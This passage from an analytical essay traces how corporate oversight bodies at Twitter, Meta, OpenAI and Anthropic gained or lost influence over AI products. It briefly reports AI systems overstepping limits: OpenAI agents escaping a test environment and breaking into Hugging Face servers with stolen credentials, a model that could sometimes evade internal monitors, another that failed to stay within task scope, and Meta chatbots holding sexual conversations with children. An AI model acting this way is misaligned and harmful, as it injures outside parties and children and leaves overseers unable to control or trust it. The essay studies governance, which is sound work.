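Twitter did not claim that anyone had absorbed the work, and outsiders took up some of it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used feeds supplied by volunteers in February 2023 to compare the algorithm's selection with a chronological one. Right-leaning accounts again gained more visibility than others. The difference disappeared after allowing for attention from Musk, verified status and style of posting, which partly answers the question that Twitter's own team had left open. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used fake accounts on the platform, by then called X, during the 2024 American election. Left-leaning and right-leaning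 fake accounts each saw more of users who shared their leaning.

These studies are useful, but outsiders can't run an experiment on two million accounts and have no say in the product. By March 2023 Twitter was also charging at least $42,000 a month for its data, more than most researchers could pay, according to a Wired report that Platformer summarised.

Meta's later record is better documented and not very reassuring. Its generative AI group, which had taken in most of the Responsible AI team, built chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. EPIC, an American privacy group that campaigns against Meta's practices, says that the company changed the chatbots' rules only after several news outlets had reported on them. A central team might have missed the problem too, but ethics staff working beside the engineers were supposed to notice just this sort of harm.

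In 2025 Meta gave product teams still more responsibility. Until then, human reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach users, which was more power than Axon's board ever had. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents under which Meta would automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Humans review only some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk.

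Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing them, and that experts still handled new and complex questions. The 90% figure is consistent with this, because most updates to an app may well be trivial. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are harder to call low-risk. Allyn and Bond note that Meta also judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger has some reason to defend the kind of work his old team did, but he also accepted that automation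 could streamline the reviews.

Current and former employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to conduct privacy reviews. Meta could therefore change who carried out the reviews but could not abolish them. Decisions about products and user data for the European Union, which regulates platforms more strictly, were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

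In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote to staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so Meta needed fewer people, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. CPO Magazine reported that another executive, Rob Sherman, had described an internal tool that flagged legal requirements but made no decisions about risk. That appears to conflict with the "instant decision" in the documents, unless the two men were describing different tools. Meta employed almost 76,000 people and cut 600 jobs from its AI division in the same week (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), so the cuts again extended beyond oversight staff.

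By 2026 Meta was building some of its oversight into software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth et al., 2026) describes controls that apply privacy requirements at the point where Meta's systems access data. These controls could bind engineers more tightly than any ethics team did, since a programmer can ignore advice more easily than a blocked request. They suit precise rules, such as who may use a record and for what, but would not help much with deciding whether a chatbot is good for a lonely teenager.

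Meta was also automating the review of users' posts. By June 2026, AI did half of that work, and the company planned to replace 90% of its content review staff, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputed posts, is separate. In April, Meta had called user protections "more important than ever" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Two months later, it was the only major American developer still resisting federal review of its AI, as Stanciuc reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026).

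## OpenAI: a governing board, a series of safety teams and a safety committee

The ethics teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta could advise product managers but could not overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's board had that power, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Since then OpenAI has created and dissolved several safety teams. A small committee of directors has meanwhile acquired a legally backed power to halt a release, though there is no public record of the committee using it.

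### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon had no comparable authority over their companies.

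On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted Altman out. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no example.

The directors were within their legal rights, but OpenAI depended on people the board did not control. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the investors could still call off the purchase.

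Microsoft had the strongest position. It had committed about $13 billion, much of it as time on the Microsoft computers that OpenAI used to train its models, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. When it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, it could plausibly have rebuilt the laboratory inside Microsoft, leaving OpenAI's directors in control of very little.

Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner were leaving the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

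The directors acted quickly, warned almost nobody, and never told the staff what Altman had supposedly concealed, so employees had little reason to take their side. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had removed him because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety.

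Toner's 2024 account has a different emphasis. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts come from interested parties, as the new board commissioned the review and Toner was on the losing side. The accounts are compatible, since a board that objects to no particular product can still lose trust in an executive partly because it cannot find out what he is doing about safety.

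In November 2023, OpenAI's board had full written authority but could not sustain an unpopular decision. This was not a clean test of whether a board could stop a dangerous release. Outsiders had admired OpenAI's unusual legal structure for years, but the staff did not accept that the directors were entitled to use it. At Google in 2018 and Axon in 2022, people had changed a company's plans by withdrawing or threatening to withdraw. At OpenAI, the same tactic restored the executive whom the board was meant to check.

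### Superalignment and a fifth of the computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, another researcher. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, and the team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than people. It had no say over releases. Its budget was unusual because OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

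The promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI also had four years to provide it and did not publish a schedule, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on course.

According to Fortune, which spoke to about half a dozen people in May 2024, the team never received anything close to 20%, and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. It still produced research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one. The aim was to study whether people could one day supervise systems that outperform them. The strong model often did better than its weak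 supervisor, though not as well as it could have done if trained on correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment but left in August for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone.

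Leike had lost an argument over resources, which gave him a motive to complain, but he may also have risked losing shares by criticising the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the same week that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company dropped it. Until then, few former members of OpenAI's safety teams could have spoken freely about those teams.

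The broken promise looks like policy–practice decoupling, applied to a computing budget instead of a rule. OpenAI earned credit for the announcement, while the technical core kept most of the chips. Another explanation for the team's decline is that Sutskever, its sponsor, had voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, and then stayed away from the office for months. A team that new loses a good deal when its sponsor falls out with the chief executive, as Tolbert and Zucker would have expected.

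### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness was a small policy team that advised OpenAI on whether the company, and the world, could cope with the systems it was trying to build. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and the other members to various teams.

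Brundage left because he wanted to be more independent and found it hard to publish on every subject he thought important, since so many people at OpenAI now reviewed what its researchers wrote. He did not claim that anyone had forced him out. His complaint is believable for a company of OpenAI's size and fame, and it shows how an internal team can lose the ability to speak publicly even without a formal ban.

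OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team a month before Brundage left. Josh Achiam led the handful of staff on it, who were supposed to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team as well. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", the others moved to different jobs, and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

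That may well be accurate. A team that explains a mission has no obvious way to get in the way of product work, so the theory that companies close bodies which become a burden fits it poorly. Neither team is known to have changed a release. OpenAI's succession of short-lived teams, each with a broad purpose and no measure of success, looks like the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell described.

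### Preparedness: disbanded or rearranged?

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in October 2023, had the much more definite job of measuring whether the company's models could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Two months later OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions.

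In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness, at a salary of $555,000. The Financial Times later reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and, a day later, OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

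The two accounts differ more over what to call the change than over the facts. In both, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin objected that no single team now saw the whole picture, and OpenAI in effect answered that one person, the head of safety, did. This only partly answers the objection, because a head of safety with many other duties may not have time to notice a danger that falls between two subjects. The company described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares to the public.

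The timing drew attention because OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If OpenAI did break up the team responsible for catastrophic risk a few weeks later, the decision would look reckless.

It is fairer to judge the change by whether product decisions changed after ordinary teams took over the work than by its timing. Microsoft and Meta gave no example of such a decision. OpenAI can give one, and it has named Jain as the person in charge.

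On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described several weeks of delays to parts of the model's development and release. The company also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

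This is some of the best evidence of recoupling at any of the companies so far. A threshold that OpenAI set in 2023, when no model was near it, delayed its most valuable product in 2026. The work of measuring dangerous capabilities evidently continued, whoever was doing it.

But OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the framework. Its agents had just broken into another company, and some of the pauses, including a two-week halt to certain training, were a direct response. Any management might have done the same without a framework. OpenAI also judged for itself when the new safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was less likely than its predecessor to overstep safety restrictions but harder to monitor, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to.

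The company can also rewrite the framework. A revision in April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document again by mid-August 2026. A limit is a weaker check when the company bound by it can change it just as a product reaches it, although revising a rule after its first serious use is sensible and the new version may be stricter.

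According to the same article, OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. This is a different quantity from the 20% promised to Superalignment, but it is a large and continuing use of computing, and OpenAI accepted it for a product it was about to sell. Perhaps safety work gets computing power more easily when a release depends on it.

### One departure and three dismissals

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left less than a year after taking the job. The Irish Times counted her departure among several prominent exits in the preceding weeks (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 11 August 2026). Her departure alone is weak evidence of whether she had any influence, because people leave jobs for many reasons.

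The later dismissals are more revealing, though both sides' accounts leave gaps. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

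Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

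OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

A company must be able to discipline people who leak its secrets, and staff are not entitled to share whatever they like with an outside evaluator. The researchers naturally describe their own conduct favorably. But OpenAI has asked the public to accept a serious charge without giving details, even though it has the documents that would support one. It would help to know exactly what the researchers sent to METR and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar exchanges before.

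The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on who is right. Internal safety researchers have few formal powers, so much of their usefulness comes from raising objections and dealing candidly with outside testers. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If so, OpenAI could keep every safety team and still learn less from them. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reports a danger, but they do little for staff who voice everyday disagreements long before anyone files a report.

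Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the board's Safety and Security Committee among the bodies to which the researchers addressed their letter.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Altman, and gave it 90 days to recommend improvements to the full board. With technical and policy staff added, six of its nine members were employees, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. The committee was therefore not very independent, and Altman was in effect helping to review his own management.

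In September 2024, on its own recommendation, the committee became an oversight body without Altman or other employees. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI had begun releasing days before. OpenAI did not mention any changes they had requested.

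At this stage the board could have weakened or abolished the committee at any time. That became harder when OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, and either could have objected to the plan.

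The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a letter reproduced by MLex, the attorneys general also told the board that recent events had "rightly shaken" public confidence in OpenAI, and that their offices would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely. DiMaggio and Powell would have called this coercive pressure, and it was far more effective than any pressure from OpenAI's own safety teams.

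The resulting agreements, from October 2025, give the committee the most detailed written powers of any oversight body discussed so far. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company it oversees. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI therefore cannot avoid the committee's control by loosening the Preparedness Framework. A contract between the foundation and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

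Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

Another clause requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, any staff, technology and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Superalignment had no similar right when managers refused its requests for chips. But the clause serves the foundation as a whole, and it does not guarantee the committee a budget or employees of its own.

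OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not explicitly give the attorney general a veto over such changes, but the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. An attempt to strip the committee of its powers could therefore lead to litigation. The committee is the only body OpenAI has created that it plainly cannot close with an internal announcement.

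OpenAI's governance still has one weakness from November 2023. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, just as the old board could dismiss Altman, but no memorandum can oblige researchers to stay or Microsoft to keep supplying computers. Delaying one model would probably meet less resistance than removing a popular chief executive, but withholding a model for a year while rivals released theirs might bring back much the same coalition that opposed Altman's removal. Two attorneys general, who own no shares in OpenAI, could now support the committee if it asked.

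### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is milder than the wording of the agreements, which refer to requiring and halting. He declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

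Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed by KPBS (2025), thought the deal would give the committee a "pretty active role". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire staff. He told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. His doubt is a fair statement of the decoupling problem, and the events of 2026 have not resolved it.

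The safety committee exists to make decisions such as whether to withhold a finished model, and it had opportunities to do so. Besides the delays to Astra, OpenAI decided in September not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the problem was the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks.

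However, OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice, and its three long posts about Astra from August and September do not mention the committee. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The article adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for his view of them.

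If the approval right works as written, the committee must at least have accepted Astra's release, including the finding that the model could sometimes evade monitoring. It may have asked for some of the safeguards first. Managers may also have delayed the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case its power had an effect without being used. These guesses are reasonable, and similar ones will always be possible about a confidential committee, but they are not evidence of influence. DeepMind's health panel can cite a redesigned button as evidence of its influence, even though it had no power to stop anything.

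In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a member who is harder to dismiss as symbolic. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in the government's model evaluations or its dealings with OpenAI. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote, which also helps OpenAI meet Delaware's condition that at least two foundation directors stay off the company's board.

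Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining. If the company had wanted only to reassure people, it would have chosen someone less openly worried. His presence makes recoupling more likely, but it would also make a public resignation more damaging if recoupling failed.

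Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee has shown very little. It could, without giving away technical secrets, publish a short note after each major release listing the conditions it had set and whether the company had met them. The agreements require an annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission, but no public report from the committee.

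### The council on well-being

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has none of the committee's powers. The company set it up in October 2025, when it was facing a lawsuit from the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its eight members specialize in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. They advise on how ChatGPT should treat people who are young or in distress, but OpenAI said from the start that it remained responsible for its decisions.

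OpenAI says council members gave early advice on which parental controls to release first and how to word the alerts that parents receive when a teenager may be in danger. This influence is modest, and the company's account is the only evidence for it.

The council's bigger test was a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced the plan on the same day as the council. According to The Wall Street Journal, the council's members unanimously opposed it at a meeting in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get round the age checks. OpenAI postponed the feature in March, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

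The council got the outcome it wanted, but how much it influenced the decision is hard to say. Staff and investors also had misgivings, the age checks were still making mistakes, and OpenAI did not publicly credit its advisers. The council probably strengthened the case against a product already in difficulty. Outsiders can discuss its role only because someone told reporters what happened at the January meeting.

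## Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Google, DeepMind and Axon could end their outside bodies or let them lapse because those bodies depended only on company promises. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are harder to close. Each is legally separate from the company and has a written power that the company has agreed to respect, and both were still operating in 2026. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts and has done so many times. The trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors but cannot make company decisions itself.

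### A charter and an irrevocable trust

In 2018 Facebook, as Meta was then called, faced criticism over Russian propaganda, hate speech in Myanmar and the harvesting of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Some critics thought it took down too many posts, and others too few. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own, and he took up a proposal from the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman for something like a supreme court. The company published the Oversight Board's charter in September 2019, and the board issued its first rulings in January 2021.

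Under the charter, the board's purpose is to protect free expression by making independent decisions about important pieces of content and by advising Meta on its policies. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members, but the board now picks its own candidates and trustees appoint them. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling Meta dislikes. Amending the charter requires Meta's agreement and majorities of both the trustees and the board.

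The trustees also manage the money. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, far more than the £50,000 DeepMind gave its health panel. The trust pays the members and their staff, and Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But this protection weakens over time, because the trust spends money every year and relies on Meta to refill it. In 2024 the board laid off some of its staff.

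### Rulings and recommendations

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days but may reject them, which is roughly the arrangement Kelsey Piper proposed for Google's council.

A Cambodian case from 2023 involved both kinds of decision. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on his Facebook page, which had millions of followers, and Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

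The Oversight Board's binding decisions cover very few posts. In 2023 the board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions, so most of its effect on ordinary users has to come through its recommendations. In a five-year review published in December 2025, the board reported that Meta had carried out, or made progress on, about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations.

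That figure is high for a body whose advice Meta is free to ignore, but the counting is generous. The board tracks changes it can confirm through published evidence separately from those Meta only reports or says it was already making. A share that includes work in progress will be larger than one limited to finished, confirmed changes. The figure also gives every recommendation the same weight, whether the board asked Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi or to rethink how it treats celebrities.

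The quality of the board's advice also depends on what Meta tells it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from ordinary enforcement. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board publicly complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook asked for its opinion on cross-check. The opinion, issued in December 2022, was critical, and Meta accepted most of its 32 recommendations at least in part. DeepMind's health reviewers could also speak publicly, but they had no standing right to a reply.

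### What the board changed about AI-made content

The Oversight Board ruling that did most to change Meta's rules on AI concerned an edited video of President Biden. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had edited the clip to repeat the moment, so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that used AI to make people appear to say words they had not said. This video used no AI and did not make Biden appear to say anything, so Meta left it up.

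In February 2024 the board agreed that the post did not break the rule, but called the rule incoherent. It recommended that the rule cover audio as well as video, and faked actions as well as faked speech, regardless of how the fake was made. It also recommended that Meta label most such posts instead of removing them. Two months later Meta, crediting the board's advice, announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made images, video and audio, and would stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule.

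Meta also faced other pressure to change its policy, because technology companies were agreeing on common labelling standards and dozens of countries had elections in 2024. Even so, the new policy closely follows the board's recommendation, and Meta named the board as a reason for the change. The decision is documented and covers a whole class of AI content, so it is better evidence of influence than DeepMind's redesigned button or the photographs on Twitter.

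Later rulings found that better wording had not fixed enforcement. In July 2024 the board ruled on AI-made nude images of two famous women, one Indian and one American. Meta had already removed the image of the American woman. A user had reported the image of the Indian woman, but Meta's system closed the report automatically because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and the company removed the image only after the board chose the case. In June 2025 the board overruled Meta on a video that used a fake version of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário to promote an online game. The board concluded that Meta was probably letting through a lot of similar fraud because it allowed only specialist teams, not its ordinary reviewers, to act on fake endorsements.

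None of this gave the board a say in Meta's own AI products. It hears disputes about what users post, so the Meta chatbots that held sexual conversations with children fell outside its ordinary work. Those chatbots were probably more dangerous than any single post the board has ruled on.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and set its automated systems to look mainly for the most serious violations. Together, these were probably the largest changes to its moderation policy since the board began work.

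The charter allows but does not require Meta to ask the board for an opinion on a policy before adopting it, and Meta did not ask. The board's first public response was mild. It welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking and said it looked forward to working with the company on the details. It was much sharper in April, when it ruled on 11 cases and wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The board ordered the removal of three posts that had encouraged violence during the British riots of 2024, and it asked Meta to study whether the user-written notes worked.

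The board's rulings on the posts were binding, but it could not reverse the policy. The Cambodian case had already exposed this weakness on a much smaller scale. The board's advice was most effective on rules that Meta did not much mind changing, and Zuckerberg very much wanted the January changes.

Meta kept the board that winter, although it was cutting ties with the fact-checkers, whose role had come out of the same period of public criticism. In late 2025 Meta at least asked for the board's opinion before making a decision about extending the user-written notes beyond the United States. In January 2026 the board took its first case about Meta's power to disable an account permanently, a penalty that users had complained about for years. In 2026 the board was still active and its remit was slowly widening, but Meta still funded it.

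### A share that elects directors

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and like DeepMind's founders they worried about what investors might make their company do. They organised Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but doesn't ensure that stockholders will elect directors who want to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, was meant to fill that gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it the company's main innovation.

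The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it the right to elect and remove certain directors but no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary stockholder business. Anthropic tied the number of those directors to time and the money it raised, so that the trust could elect a majority of the board within four years at most.

In practice the trust filled its board seats slowly. It chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, in February and Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. The trust's appointees then held four of the seven seats, within the deadline.

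The majority lasted a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and in early October the trust had still not replaced him, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, usually breaks a tie, though there is no sign that the board split along these lines. So while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one. Finding a director with no conflicting interests in a fast-moving industry takes time, but filling seats is the trust's main job.

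### Who the trustees are

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They hold no equity in Anthropic, so a rising share price does not make them richer. In this respect they are better placed than OpenAI's employees were in November 2023.

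The trust's membership has changed almost completely. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust had four trustees and an empty seat by October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

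These are serious people with little to gain from flattering Anthropic. But none of them made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are supposed to have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic would presumably answer that the trustees choose directors and do not test models. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed his judgement about how economies respond to sudden change. That is useful, but it would not help him much in deciding whom to believe if the chief executive said a model was safe to release and a researcher disagreed.

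### What survived the stock market listing

Anthropic's original 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The share required rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic argued that the structure was an experiment and that it needed a way to correct mistakes. This is a fair reason, but the company did not publish the thresholds for three years, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to overrule the trust.

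In October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. On 22 October a Wall Street Journal report, carried in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its share prospectus four days later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust agreement among the 33 exhibits. Anthropic thus disclosed the agreement as part of going public, after three years of unsuccessful requests.

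Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the trust's structure. On paper, the trust survived the listing intact. It still elects four of the seven directors, although Zinner notes that one of those seats requires additional approval. Its power does not expire.

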